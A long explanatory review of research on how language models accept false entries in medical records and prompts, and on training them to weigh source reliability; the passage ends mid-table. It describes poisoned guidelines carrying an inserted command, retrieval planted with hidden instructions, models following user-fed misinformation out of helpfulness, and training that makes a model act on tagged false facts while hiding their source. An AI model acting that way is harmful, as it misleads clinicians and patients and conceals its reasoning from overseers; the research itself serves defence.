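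The drop for "many people support it" is much larger, to about 0.3 times the former odds. The models may have learned that people often defend health myths this way. Or they may simply have become more likely to reject any claim, which always helps when every claim is false. Some evidence supports the second explanation. When asked to look for fallacies, models wrongly reported them in up to 62% of the neutral prompts.

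### Differences between models

OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while Google's small Gemma 3 4B accepted about 64%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% on average, and those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. Size wasn't the only factor, though, since OpenAI's mid-sized gpt-oss-20B had the lowest acceptance rate of any model that answered.

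To avoid rewarding refusals, the researchers also calculated a robustness score, the geometric mean of resistance to false claims and success at recognising fallacies. GPT-4o recognised 89.7% of the fallacies, so its score would be

$$\sqrt{(1-0.106)\times 0.897}\approx 0.90$$

A model that refuses to answer gets full marks for resistance but almost none for recognition, so its overall score, the product of the two, is close to zero.

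Models fine-tuned on medicine did consistently worse than general ones, even though they should know more about which advice is wrong. Perhaps fine-tuning on medical text, nearly all of it correct, teaches a model to continue such text instead of questioning it. Size may also be a reason, because many medical models are small. Comparing each medical model with the general model it was built from would help separate the two explanations.

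### Invented diseases and tests

In an earlier study in *Communications Medicine*, the same group (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 300 physician-written cases, each containing one disease, sign or test that doesn't exist. They counted a response as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. Without any warning, the models did this in 50% to 82.7% of cases, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). Some confidently explained the invented conditions.

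The researchers then added one line to the prompt, cautioning that the information might be inaccurate.

| | Without the caution | With the caution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| Average of all six models | 66% | 44% |
| Average of the other five (calculated) | 69% | 48% |

Mount Sinai's press release, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, quotes a researcher who says that the caution cut errors "nearly in half". That understates the reduction for GPT-4o and overstates the average reduction, which was a third.

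Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, made no real difference. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most likely words, so if the most likely response to an invented syndrome is to explain it, the model only does so more consistently.

A response also passed if it left out the invented detail, so a passing response doesn't always include a warning. If a model ignores a nonexistent blood test in a chart, the doctor won't learn that the chart has a false entry.

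How much these results apply to hospitals is debatable. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classifies this test as not mimicking real-world use, because it deliberately misrepresents facts. A typing error can produce a word that doesn't exist, but most chart errors, such as "daily" for "weekly", use ordinary words. Rare diseases, new tests and local abbreviations can also look invented to a model. A test with only invented terms can't measure the harm done when a caution makes the model doubt these real terms too. In FaithEval, telling models to look for conflicts slightly lowered their accuracy on texts that had none.

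A later Mount Sinai study tested reminders against a different danger, unsafe instructions. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes how 20 open models chose between safe and potentially harmful actions in 601 cases, 100 of which came from MIMIC. Reminders to verify a request or refer it to someone else lowered harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. About a fifth of the groups of ten identical runs contained more than one kind of response, so one safe answer is weak evidence that a model will answer safely next time.

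### A real guideline and an altered copy

Someone can alter the trusted guidelines that a hospital gives a model for checking chart entries, as well as the entries themselves. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) showed 21 models a genuine guideline excerpt and an altered copy for each of 500 cases. The alterations included changed doses, deleted allergy information and an inserted command to prioritize the altered guideline. The models chose the altered copy in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions.

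The order of the two texts mattered more than their content. Models chose the first guideline in 82% of cases when it was genuine and in 63% when it was altered. In 67% of the wrong choices, the model described the two guidelines as equivalent or nearly so. The models mostly failed to notice the difference and then seem to have chosen the first text by default.

The preprint also reports that models did worst on the most dangerous changes, choosing guidelines with a deleted drug warning in 61.7% of cases. However, the ten categories in that breakdown total 12,002 decisions and 5,616 errors, while the whole study had only 10,500 decisions and 4,266 errors. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, the overall error rate and the effect of order are safer to rely on than the ranking of changes.

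### Why models believe clinical prose

Eyal Klang, one of the leaders of the *Lancet Digital Health* study, said that a claim's correctness matters less to these models than its wording. The study can't establish this because it included no correct claims, and the false claims in the discharge notes were different from those on Reddit.

The difference between the false recommendations in the discharge notes and the myths from Reddit could matter a great deal. One note recommended cold milk for patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. Others advised avoiding citrus before laboratory tests, or dissolving a laxative in hot water to activate it. These recommendations are wrong but sound harmless, and doctors once treated ulcers with milk. The Reddit myths included putting garlic in the rectum. Models have probably also read many articles that debunk popular myths, but none about a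 recommendation that two physicians had just made up.

Even if the claims had been equally hard to judge, a sensible reader would believe discharge notes more often, because they are usually right. Suppose that 99% of recommendations in discharge notes are correct and 80% of health claims on Reddit are (both figures are invented). A reader then meets a claim of a kind that is 20 times as common among false claims as among true ones. Bayes' rule gives

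$$\frac{99}{1}\times\frac{1}{20}\approx 5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{4}{1}\times\frac{1}{20}=0.2$$

as the odds that it is true. The reader should give the claim an 83% chance of being true in the discharge note and a 17% chance on Reddit. A model could thus accept far more false claims from notes than from posts without making any mistake in weighing them.

Another explanation is that models take medical vocabulary and a confident tone as signs of expertise, whoever wrote the text. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* calls a similar effect on human readers "clinical language shielding". It also cites research by Markowitz and Hancock that found language models more likely than people to accept what they read as true. A response to style could explain why models accepted discharge notes more readily than Reddit posts, which a general tendency to accept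 text can't explain.

The clinical scenarios are evidence that style is not the whole explanation. Models seldom accepted the false claims in these scenarios, even though they also described patients and treatments realistically and, according to Science-Based Medicine, all the prompts were similar in length and structure. Either those claims were easier to recognise as false, or something else about discharge notes makes models accept what they say.

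Models may also go along with false entries because developers train them to be helpful with whatever they are given. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, studied illogical requests for medical information. According to an earlier version of their paper, models put helpfulness ahead of critical reasoning even when they knew the information was wrong. The researchers tested three models from OpenAI's GPT family and two from Meta's Llama family, according to Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts*.

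Helpfulness doesn't explain the 46% well, because the helpful response to "does this contain an error?" is to find the error. It better explains the failures on invented diseases, where the user wanted the case interpreted. Many of those failures didn't come from a lack of knowledge, because a one-line caution with no medical information prevented them. But telling a model that a text may be inaccurate both invites it to criticise the text and gives it a reason to trust the text less, and either could produce the improvement.

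Text with no clinical authority can also influence models' answers. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled advertisement raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. An advertisement is very weak evidence that a drug suits a particular patient. The result resembles the small models' response to the dog's opinion, where merely mentioning an answer made the models more likely to give it.

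To separate the explanations, researchers would need to put the same recommendations, some true and some false, into discharge notes, Reddit posts and scenarios. If models still accepted the false recommendations more often in the notes, differences between the claims could not be the reason. Comparing that increase with the increase for true recommendations would then show whether the models had become more credulous or better at using the source.

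### Newer models and errors in real notes

All the models in the *Lancet Digital Health* study date from 2025 or earlier, and the best models of late 2026 are much more capable, but better models don't necessarily pass on fewer false entries. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tested newer open models, including two from Google's Gemma 4 family, on notes to which another model had added overcalls (diagnoses that go beyond the evidence). The two models that were most accurate on the original records, both of them Gemma models, repeated the most overcalls, and the least accurate model repeated the fewest.

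This runs against the trend in the Mount Sinai study, where larger models mostly did better. The difference may come from the tasks, since the Mount Sinai models were prompted to look for errors. A model that simply uses a note may pick up its false statements along with its true ones, and a more careful reader will pick up more of both. With only seven readers, the pattern could also be chance.

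Longer false statements seemed to propagate more often. Overcalls that Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, one of the writing models, added in 1 to 6 words propagated in 6.6% of cases. For overcalls of 7 to 12 words, the rate was about 14% for both writing models. These groups were small, and the paper describes the effect of length as only suggestive.

False entries also get into notes without anyone planting them. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI scribes already in use and found about 47 distinct errors in allergies and medicine lists across 33 consultations. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. Doctors give aspirin for a suspected heart attack, so a later reader who believes the note might withhold it. In another consultation, a man gave his name as John Smith, and the note described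 him as "a 32-year-old woman".

The patient's name may reveal the second error. The false aspirin allergy, like the wrong bisoprolol dose, cannot be detected from the note, but the recording would at least show that the answer was inaudible.

### Harm to patients

None of these experiments counted patients harmed because a model repeated a false entry. The *Lancet* text on the Mount Sinai study lists the lack of evidence on health outcomes as a limitation, and the study of safety reminders states that it does not estimate risk in working hospitals.

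That risk depends not only on the acceptance rate but also on how many records contain a dangerous false entry and how often clinicians miss it. If 1% of records contain one, models pass on 46% of these entries, and clinicians miss half of those, then 230 in every 100,000 summaries would mislead a clinician. The 46% comes from a study that didn't test summaries, and the other two figures are assumptions.

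The errors also differ in severity. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) tested five models on 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that doesn't exist. They object to counting every unsupported detail equally because, for a clinician, acting on an invented treatment protocol is quite different from trusting an invented citation. By the same reasoning, an error about cold milk and a wrongly recorded aspirin allergy should not count equally.

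Most evidence from actual care concerns models that question clinicians. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomized trial of a model that raised red alerts when it judged the documented information incorrect or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of the encounters and partly in 57.3%, and the experts considered the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 71.6%.

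Good alerts therefore don't guarantee good decisions. The trial found no evidence that the system changed prescribing, but its estimates were imprecise. For correct antibiotic use, the results are compatible with anything from a 50% drop in the odds to a 50% rise. The trial also doesn't show what happens when a model accepts a false entry, because the model then raises no alert.

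## Training models to use reliability information in the prompt

In the Mount Sinai study of invented diseases, a one-line caution reduced how often models treated the diseases as real from 66% to 44%. But a caution works only if somebody remembers to add it, and it doesn't identify which records are doubtful. Researchers have therefore tried to train models to weigh records without a caution. Some train a model on worked examples in which each record has a reliability label. Others use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more frequent. A third group leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a second model to score the records.

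### Credibility-aware Generation

The use of labelled examples goes back to Credibility-aware Generation, the method that Pan and colleagues proposed in 2024. They had found that models given labels in the prompt made little use of them, so they converted existing question-answering data into lessons:

1. A search program scored how well each document or sentence matched the question, and sorted them into high, medium and low credibility.
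2. GPT-3.5 received the question, the labelled documents and the right answer, and wrote an explanation that drew on both the documents and their labels.
3. The explanation replaced the original answer as the text for the model to learn.

GPT-3.5 was itself bad at using labels, which is why it needed the right answer. It only had to explain a known result. The paper gives the number of examples as about 15,000. (Its appendix lists 27,440, and the two figures agree only without the 12,552 from a medical set, PubMedQA.)

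The model then learned to minimise

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta\big(y_i\mid x,(c_1,d_1),\dots,(c_n,d_n),y_{<i}\big)$$

Here *x* is the question, *c*ⱼ is the label on document *d*ⱼ, *y*ᵢ is the *i*th piece of the explanation, *y*₍<ᵢ₎ is the pieces before it, and θ is the model's parameters. This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. It has no term for reliability, so a model learns to use the labels only as far as they help it predict the explanation.

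In the tests, the labels also reflected a document's age and source. With 3 for high, 2 for medium and 1 for low, the rule is

$$\text{rt\_score}=\max\left(R-\left\lfloor\frac{T}{\text{threshold}}\right\rfloor,\,1\right),\qquad \text{Cred}=\min(\text{rt\_score},\,S)$$

where *R* is relevance, *T* is the document's age, the threshold is how long such news stays current, and *S* is the grade of the source. Take a newspaper report on a drug recall that matches the question closely (*R* = 3), is 100 days old, and concerns a subject on which news stays current for 90 days. Dividing 100 by 90 and rounding down gives 1, so the rt_score is 2. The newspaper has a grade of 3, and the smaller number is 2, so the report gets a medium label. If the same text came from a source with a grade of 1, its label would be low.

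The test on polluted news used 480 questions from news quizzes. Each came with a true article and with fakes, which language models had written to support a wrong option. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly when three quarters of the articles were fake:

| Model | No labels | Labels in the prompt | Labels, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 20.4 | 31.5 | 61.3 |
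| Llama 2 13B | 20.4 | 22.7 | 48.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 17.9 | 21.3 | 44.2 |

Training nearly doubled Mistral's score. The researchers had ordered the fake articles themselves, so they knew which ones were fake and gave each a low source grade. The models did not have to identify the fakes, so the method teaches a model to act on someone else's judgement of a record.

### How much the labels contributed

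Pan and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B on the same questions and documents, but left out the labels and used the original short answers instead of explanations. When labels were included in the test, this model scored 38.3%, or about 42% according to another table in the paper. At least three quarters of Llama's gain on polluted news therefore seems to come from practice at answering from documents. When only half or two thirds of the articles were fake, the model trained without labels did slightly better than the one trained with them. The paper reports no such comparison for Mistral, which had the largest gain.

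When questions about current events came with many outdated or irrelevant articles, the label-trained Llama scored 82.6% and the other Llama scored 58.9%. The difference could come from the explanations as much as from the labels.

The simplest way to use a label is to discard every document marked "low". On the polluted news, untrained Mistral then scored only 22.3% and ChatGPT 29.1%, which is hard to explain because discarding those documents should have removed all the fakes. Perhaps it also removed many true articles, since the rule lowers the label of a reliable article that matches the question poorly. The scoring may also have missed right answers, since it looked for the exact wording of the answer key. Either problem would affect the other news scores too.

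The trained Llama 2 7B scored 14.4 points higher on average when the researchers replaced the search program's labels with perfect ones, which marked the supporting evidence high and everything else low. They tested this on three sets of questions with irrelevant documents.

### Judging a source by its past answers

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, trained models to judge a source from its earlier answers rather than from a label someone has assigned. The sources are other language models, called peers, and the prompt lists five earlier questions with each peer's answers.

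The prompt does not list the correct answers, unlike the river forecasts in Guan's study. In one example, four peers state when spring begins in the United States. A model that can answer correctly on its own gets some evidence about the reliability of George, the only peer to say 21 March. It gets very little evidence about peers from questions it cannot answer.

The researchers first put the history, the new question and the peers' new answers in one prompt, and rewarded the model for a correct final answer. There were two peers, one always right and one always wrong. When the peers also showed their reasoning, training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on maths problems from 56.7% to 86.5%.

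The model was comparing the two peers' new arguments and mostly ignoring their histories, although it had seemed to learn whom to trust. The researchers tested this by swapping the peers, so that the one with the good history was wrong and the one with the bad history was right. A model that relied on history would have failed badly, but this one still scored 81.1%. When both peers were wrong and gave only their answers, a model trained with answer-only peers scored 5.4%, while the same model trained without peers scored 64.9%.

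Epistemic Context Learning splits the work into two stages:

1. The model sees only the history. It writes a profile of the peers and names the most reliable one, and gets a reward if the name is right.
2. The model sees its profile, the new question and the new answers, but not the history. It gets a reward if its final answer is right.

Splitting the task into separate prompts stops the model from choosing a peer by looking at the new answers. When the researchers gave both rewards for a single combined prompt, the model learned to choose peers this way, and its answers got worse.

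| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | Maths, answers only | Maths, with reasoning | Coding, answers only | Coding, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 73.0% | 86.5% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| One stage, with both rewards | 62.2% | 75.7% | 55.4% | 82.4% |
| Two stages, final reward only | 75.7% | 94.6% | 77.0% | 91.9% |
| Two stages, with both rewards | 81.1% | 100% | 89.2% | 100% |

The scores of 100% are less impressive than they look, because one peer was always right and the model only had to find and copy it. The tests were also small. All the maths scores are multiples of 1/37, so there were probably 37 problems, and the fall from 73.0% to 62.2% would be a difference of four problems. The coding results are more reliable because they apparently come from 74 problems.

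A harder test had four peers, three of which gave deliberately wrong answers. With answers only, Qwen3-4B scored 82.2% on 90 general questions and 67.5% on 40 difficult science questions. A model trained without the history scored 70.0% and 47.5%. Qwen3-8B reached only 50.0% on the science questions, below the 52.5% it got with no peers. Because there were only 40 science questions, each score on them is uncertain by about 15 points either way. Larger models often gained from the two stages without training, and Gemini 3 Pro went from 90% to 100% on the science questions.

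With the two stages, swapping the peers reduced Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by more than 40%. So the model was now using the history, but it would also follow a good source that had started giving wrong answers or that an attacker had taken over. Five correct answers in a row are modest evidence, since someone who starts with no opinion of a peer should expect its next answer to be right about 86% of the time.

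### Rewards for using documents

*SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes "source-aware" reinforcement learning for agents that search the web or a document collection. "Source" here means either the agent's memory or its search results, rather than an individual document.

For every search, the program fetches three passages from Wikipedia and separately prompts the model for information from memory. The agent sees both, declares which it is relying on, and answers. It is rewarded for a correct answer, for the right format, and for an answer that matches the declared source. The reward for matching is the same whether the agent copies a true passage or a false one. Only the reward for correct answers favours the better source, and it mainly teaches the agent when to prefer search to memory.

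The method makes agents more open about their evidence. A judge model found reasoning unsupported by the information provided in 16.08% of cases for Search-R1, an earlier search agent, and in 4.05% for SOAR. Most of the drop came from showing memory and search separately, which alone lowered the rate to 6.75%. SOAR's average accuracy across seven question sets was 41.4%, compared with 38.6% for the best earlier method on the same small model.

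Huang and colleagues also put misleading passages into 5% of the training examples, choosing questions that the model could answer from memory. This lowered SOAR's later accuracy by 1.9 points and that of three other methods by 3.3 to 3.9 points. The test measures how much bad training data harms an agent, not whether the agent recognises a false passage. It would be reasonable for an agent to learn from those examples to rely more on memory, since its memory was right and the passages were wrong. The researchers leave deliberate misinformation to future work.

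*EvidenceRL* (2026) describes a method that rewards models for giving diagnoses and legal answers that agree with the retrieved evidence, and acknowledges that this assumes the evidence is reliable. If a chart wrongly listed methotrexate as "daily", such training would reward a model for repeating the error.

A reward can also penalize a model for adopting false statements. In *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption from Contaminated Retrieval*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) mixed good evidence with planted falsehoods and hidden instructions. An answer earned +1 if it was correct, complete and clean, −1 if it repeated a planted falsehood or obeyed a hidden instruction, and 0 in most other cases, including a needless refusal. Qwen3.5-4B's share of fully successful answers on 325 questions rose from 22.5% to 26.5%, but after correction for the number of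 comparisons, the increase could easily be due to chance.

The model already answered 85% of the questions correctly before training, but 203 of its 276 correct answers also repeated a planted phrase. After training, 196 of its 282 correct answers did. Some of these repetitions may be harmless, because the program that looked for these phrases also searched the model's reasoning and could miss cases where the model mentioned a phrase only to reject it.

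Under this reward, a model that refused every test question would score 0, which is better than the average of about −0.50 that the untrained model would get. Yet none of the trained models refused more than four of the 325 questions. The untrained model had refused only three, so training probably had too few refusals to reward.

### Belief that a tag switches on

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted a model that believes whatever appears inside a special tag. Safety testers sometimes need a model to hold a false belief, such as that nobody is testing it, so they can see how it behaves.

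An existing method trains a model on thousands of invented articles written as if one false fact were true, and needs a new round of training for each fact. Sutradhar and Roger instead trained one model on documents about many facts, and put a tag stating the relevant fact before each document. The model had to predict the document, so it learned to write as if the tagged fact were common knowledge.

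The researchers measured how often the model acted on a new false fact without mentioning the tag. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 9% originally, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. They then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact and never naming the tag as its source.

The model did not necessarily reject the facts outside the original 9%. When it accepted a tagged fact, it almost always said where the fact came from, which is what a nurse would want. Much of the training removed this attribution. In one example, the tag gives 1995 as the year of Apple's founding, and the trained model's reasoning includes "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995". After training, the larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of the facts but omitted the source in at most 20% of cases.

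A model trained only on the documents had a belief rate of 56% even when the prompt had no tag. To confine the trust to the tag, the researchers mixed ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact into the training data. They also included true facts so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. Some of the trust still spread beyond the tag. When the researchers searched the models' internal activity for words such as "false" and "wrong", they found fewer in the trained models than in the original, even for false statements outside the tag.

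These words almost disappeared for false statements inside the tag, which suggests that the training changed more than the wording of the answers. But Sutradhar and Roger point out that the reinforcement learning may simply have taught the model not to mention the tag.

If a model can learn to trust text based on a tag, hospital software could put the pharmacy's verified entries inside the tag and leave everything else outside. The software would then have to delete the tag from all incoming documents, because anyone who could write it could make the model treat any claim as true. A hospital would also want the opposite reward, given when the model names the tag as its source.

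### A separate reliability scorer

If the scorer is separate from the answering model, a hospital can keep it when changing models, and people can inspect its scores. In *TRACE*, Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026) trained a small, one-billion-parameter model to rate web text from 0.1 to 1.0.

The training scores started from three organisations' ratings of each source. Most were above 0.8, so the researchers created worse texts by damaging good ones in eight ways. They then multiplied the source's score by an estimate of how much information survived, which was 40% after replacing words with their opposites, 50% after altering numbers, and 92% after adding stray punctuation. An article from a source rated 0.9 would therefore score 0.36 after words were replaced with their opposites.

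No source appeared in both the training and the test articles. Otherwise, the scorer could have identified a newspaper by its style and reproduced the rating from training. On new sources, the scorer's average error was 0.09, and it explained 78% of the variation in the scores. The best small model without this training explained 58%.

The scores themselves have a problem that the split does not solve. Every undamaged BBC article gets the same score, even if one of them is wrong. Six of the eight kinds of damage leave visible marks, such as scrambled sentences and misspelt words, so a scorer can do well by detecting broken English, but forged and mistaken records usually read well. The scorer also does not use dates or authors.

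Chandra and colleagues showed the scores to people using a search engine, so they did not test whether the scores improve a model's answers. A program could give the scores to a model as labels in the prompt or by adjusting the model's attention, as Adila and colleagues did with their credibility scores. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes using reliability earlier, when the search step ranks the documents. Its program multiplies a score for how well each document matches the question by a reliability figure for that type of source. The paper limits its claims about planted documents to cases where the source type can be identified.

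A scorer gives every model the same number, but how much a model should rely on a source also depends on the model itself. Kawada and Kellis argue that training should take account of the model's own errors, the source's reliability and any common cause behind several sources.

### Shortcuts that training can teach

A model can earn high marks in training without learning to weigh records. Each of these shortcuts works on some training sets and fails on a suitable control:

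| Shortcut | Control that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Obey the label | A "high" label on a record with an impossible value, and a "low" label on a correct one |
| Ignore all documents | True records that correct the model's own mistakes |
| Trust every document | Plausible false records on questions that the model can answer |
| Favour the commonest source | Cases where the usual source is wrong and the prompt contains evidence of this |

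A model trained with Credibility-aware Generation could still take the first shortcut. The method's perfect labels show how much a model gains from following good advice, but testing whether it can resist bad advice would require wrong labels. Rewarding models for following hints, which may have taught small models to believe a dog, would encourage the same habit.

Xu and colleagues' tests of their training on 100 facts could not have detected a model that ignores all documents. The test of fine-tuning against repetition has a similar weakness.

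*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests asking a model the same question under four conditions: with a verified update, with a plausible false update, with too little evidence, and with an instruction to answer from a counterfactual document. Testers would then report how often the model switches its answer when it should and when it shouldn't. This would catch models that ignore documents, because they fail on the verified updates, as well as models that trust every document and so fail on the false ones.

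In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) used a simple game and found that favouring the most common source is a particular danger in reinforcement learning. A key opens an ordinary chest four times out of five, but a few chests have a changed lock that only a hammer opens. If the key fails, the player can't tell whether the lock has changed or the failure was bad luck. When 5% of locks have changed, Bayes' rule gives a 21% chance of a changed lock after one failure and 57% after two.

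The researchers trained tiny models on nine million games by a player who followed Bayes' rule. The models chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two, almost exactly as they should. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only winning, changed these figures to 10% and 77%. The models won more often, but their choices no longer matched the probabilities. The same effect would be harmful in a medical summary, because a model rewarded only for picking the likelier reading of a chart gets no reward for mentioning a 17% chance of an overdose.

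When the original games showed the hammer at the right moment at most once in 232 decisions, the models did not learn to switch in any of 90 training runs. They used the hammer even less than before, because they kept winning with the key. With four to eight times as much training, they learned to switch in 15 of 20 runs.

This kind of training compares attempts in groups, so a group can teach the switch only if at least one attempt switches and wins. If an attempt does so with probability *q*, and there are *M* groups of *N* attempts, the expected number of useful groups is

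$$M\left(1-(1-q)^N\right)$$

About 35 successes gave a model an even chance of learning the switch. If a model correctly questions a false record in one attempt out of 1,000, it needs about 4,400 groups of eight attempts to reach 35 successes. This threshold was measured on models with at most 85 million parameters and varied with the training method, so it may be quite different for a large model. Still, the number of successes needed explains why training on mostly accurate records teaches a model to accept records.

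Planting more false records in the training data, the obvious remedy, can teach a model the wrong error rate. The models in the game learned how often each lock changed. If a model similarly learned that half of all records are false, and was then used in a hospital where 1% are, its initial odds that a record is false would be 99 times too high. Varying the error rate during training and stating it in the prompt might prevent this.

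### New sources and new kinds of error

Chandra and colleagues tested their scorer on four outside collections of fact-checked claims, counting a score of 0.5 or more as "reliable". It classified 82% of the claims from Snopes correctly, 78% from PolitiFact, 75% from FEVER and 71% from LIAR. These claims are ordinary sentences without scrambled words, so the training carried over to some extent. But on FEVER, a set of simple rules based on features such as readability and the number of names classified 72% correctly. Such rules cannot check facts, so most of the scorer's success on FEVER may not require fact-checking.

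Trust in a tag carried over more easily. After reinforcement learning, three families of models acted on 74% to 100% of false claims from two public collections without mentioning the tag. Rewriting a fact as a news article or policy document reduced the effect before reinforcement learning, but afterwards two of the families still had a rate of at least 69% on the rewritten facts. Trust may carry over easily because believing whatever is in a tag takes no judgement.

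Epistemic Context Learning also worked with two, three or four peers and with histories of two to eight rounds. But the main tests always included one good peer. The version that rewards naming a peer also requires the model to name one, even if none deserves trust.

Pan and colleagues trained their models only on labels for relevance, but the models also used labels for age and source. The label "low" is the same word whatever the reason for it. A hospital could therefore define its own labels without retraining the model, but this training would not make the model more careful with a false entry that nobody has labelled "low".

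## Training models to learn more from reliable sources

A reliability label affects only how a model reads the documents in its prompt. Most of a model's knowledge comes from its training texts, including the usual dose of a drug, which it compares with the dose in a patient's chart. If those texts gave the wrong dose, the model will check the chart against that error. Ideally, it would have learned more from a pharmacology textbook than from a forum post.

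### How pretraining loses the source

Most of the text for pretraining, the long first stage of training, comes from the web. Programs that collect web pages usually save the addresses too, but few models are trained on them. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, explain that developers normally discard each document's source, author, date and topic while preparing the text. Developers also cut long documents into pieces, so a later piece may lack even the title.

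Suppose the textbook says that arthritis patients take methotrexate "once a week" and the forum post says "every day". Training on either sentence changes the model's parameters to make that sentence's words more likely. The size of the change depends on how badly the model predicted the words, not on who wrote them, so the forum post's error can change the model more than the textbook's correct schedule if the model already expects "once a week".

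Many pages still contain clues to their source, such as the publisher's name and a recognisable style. But a model that can correctly label a site as unreliable can still have learned to repeat its claims.

### Learning which tag to trust

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, first circulated in 2023, tested whether a model can learn to absorb more from a source that has been right before. Two random strings of six characters, called tags, stood for a reliable and an unreliable source. The experiment had five steps:

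1. The researchers took 4,000 famous people and replaced their names with random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra.
2. They wrote definitions consisting of a tag, an alias and a name. Definitions with the reliable tag gave the right name, and those with the unreliable tag gave a wrong one.
3. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on these definitions and on separate questions and answers, such as "What did xyz do?" and "Queen". The answers showed which definitions were right.
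4. They then fine-tuned the model on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but without any questions.
5. They asked the model about the new aliases.

The model gave more answers that fitted the definitions when the definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but persisted over 20 repetitions with new tags and aliases. Because the tags were random strings, the difference could only have come from the questions and answers in step 3.

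The researchers call this implicit meta-learning. "Meta-learning" means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because they used ordinary training, with no special method to teach it. Distinguishing between the two kinds of definition did not help the model in step 4. It learned to predict both equally well, but used one kind more when answering questions later.

The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with size. That doesn't prove larger models judge sources better, because the test also requires knowing facts about the people. A small model that doesn't know where Socrates lived can't tell that a definition naming him is wrong.

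The model favored the reliable tag more as the tags became more accurate, and it treated the two tags alike when each was right half the time. With tags that were 95% accurate, it learned more from the occasional wrong definition tagged reliable than from the occasional right one tagged unreliable. This was too much trust in the tags, because for each person with a wrong definition, the training data also had five answers that contradicted it.

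### The result with a new tag

In step 4, the researchers also included definitions with a new tag that the model had never seen. If the model had learned to trust the reliable tag, it should have learned less from definitions with the new one. But when asked directly who an alias referred to, it did better on definitions with the new tag than on those with the reliable tag.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain this. When they trained on all the data in a single stage, the model learned more from text with the reliable tag than from text with the new one. The two-stage experiment therefore shows that the model learned less from a source that had been wrong, but not that it learned more from a source that had been right than from an unfamiliar one.

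The effect disappeared when the name came before the alias, probably because models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

### Possible explanations

One explanation concerns gradients. The gradient of an example is the direction in which a change of parameters would make the model predict that example worse, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. Let *g*_d be the gradient of a definition, *g*_q the gradient of a question about the same alias with its answer, and η the size of the training step. A small step on the definition changes the error on the question, *L*_q, by about

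$$\Delta L_q\approx-\eta\,(g_d\cdot g_q)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and learning the definition also improves the answer. The researchers found that after step 3 the gradients were more alike for the reliable tag, even for aliases the model had not yet seen. They don't know why training aligns the gradients. A theory about training on small batches of examples predicts that larger batches weaken the effect. Larger batches did weaken it, but the models also learned less overall.

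A model might instead store each definition's tag and use it when answering. This seems unlikely, because a simple classifier could not identify an alias's tag from the model's internal activity. A definition's apparent reliability seems to affect what the model stores, and the model may be unable to reassess that reliability later.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the effect as inference to the best explanation. On this account, the model infers from the questions and answers that a source is reliable, which affects how it later learns from that source. This is close to updating by Bayes' rule, but the account doesn't predict the result with the new tag.

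### Web addresses in pretraining

A setup with random tags and 4,000 aliases is very different from real pretraining. There, the closest equivalent of a tag is a document's web address, which a developer can add back before the text.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, call their version of this MeCo. For the first 90% of pretraining, each document follows a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", which the model sees but isn't trained to predict. For the last 10%, the documents have no addresses, so that the model also works without them. This stage is necessary because a model that saw addresses throughout pretraining scored 50.3 on average when tested without them, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model.

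The researchers trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens (small pieces of text). They averaged the scores on ten tests, mostly of general knowledge and common sense.

| Text before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| None, with 240 billion tokens | 56.7 |
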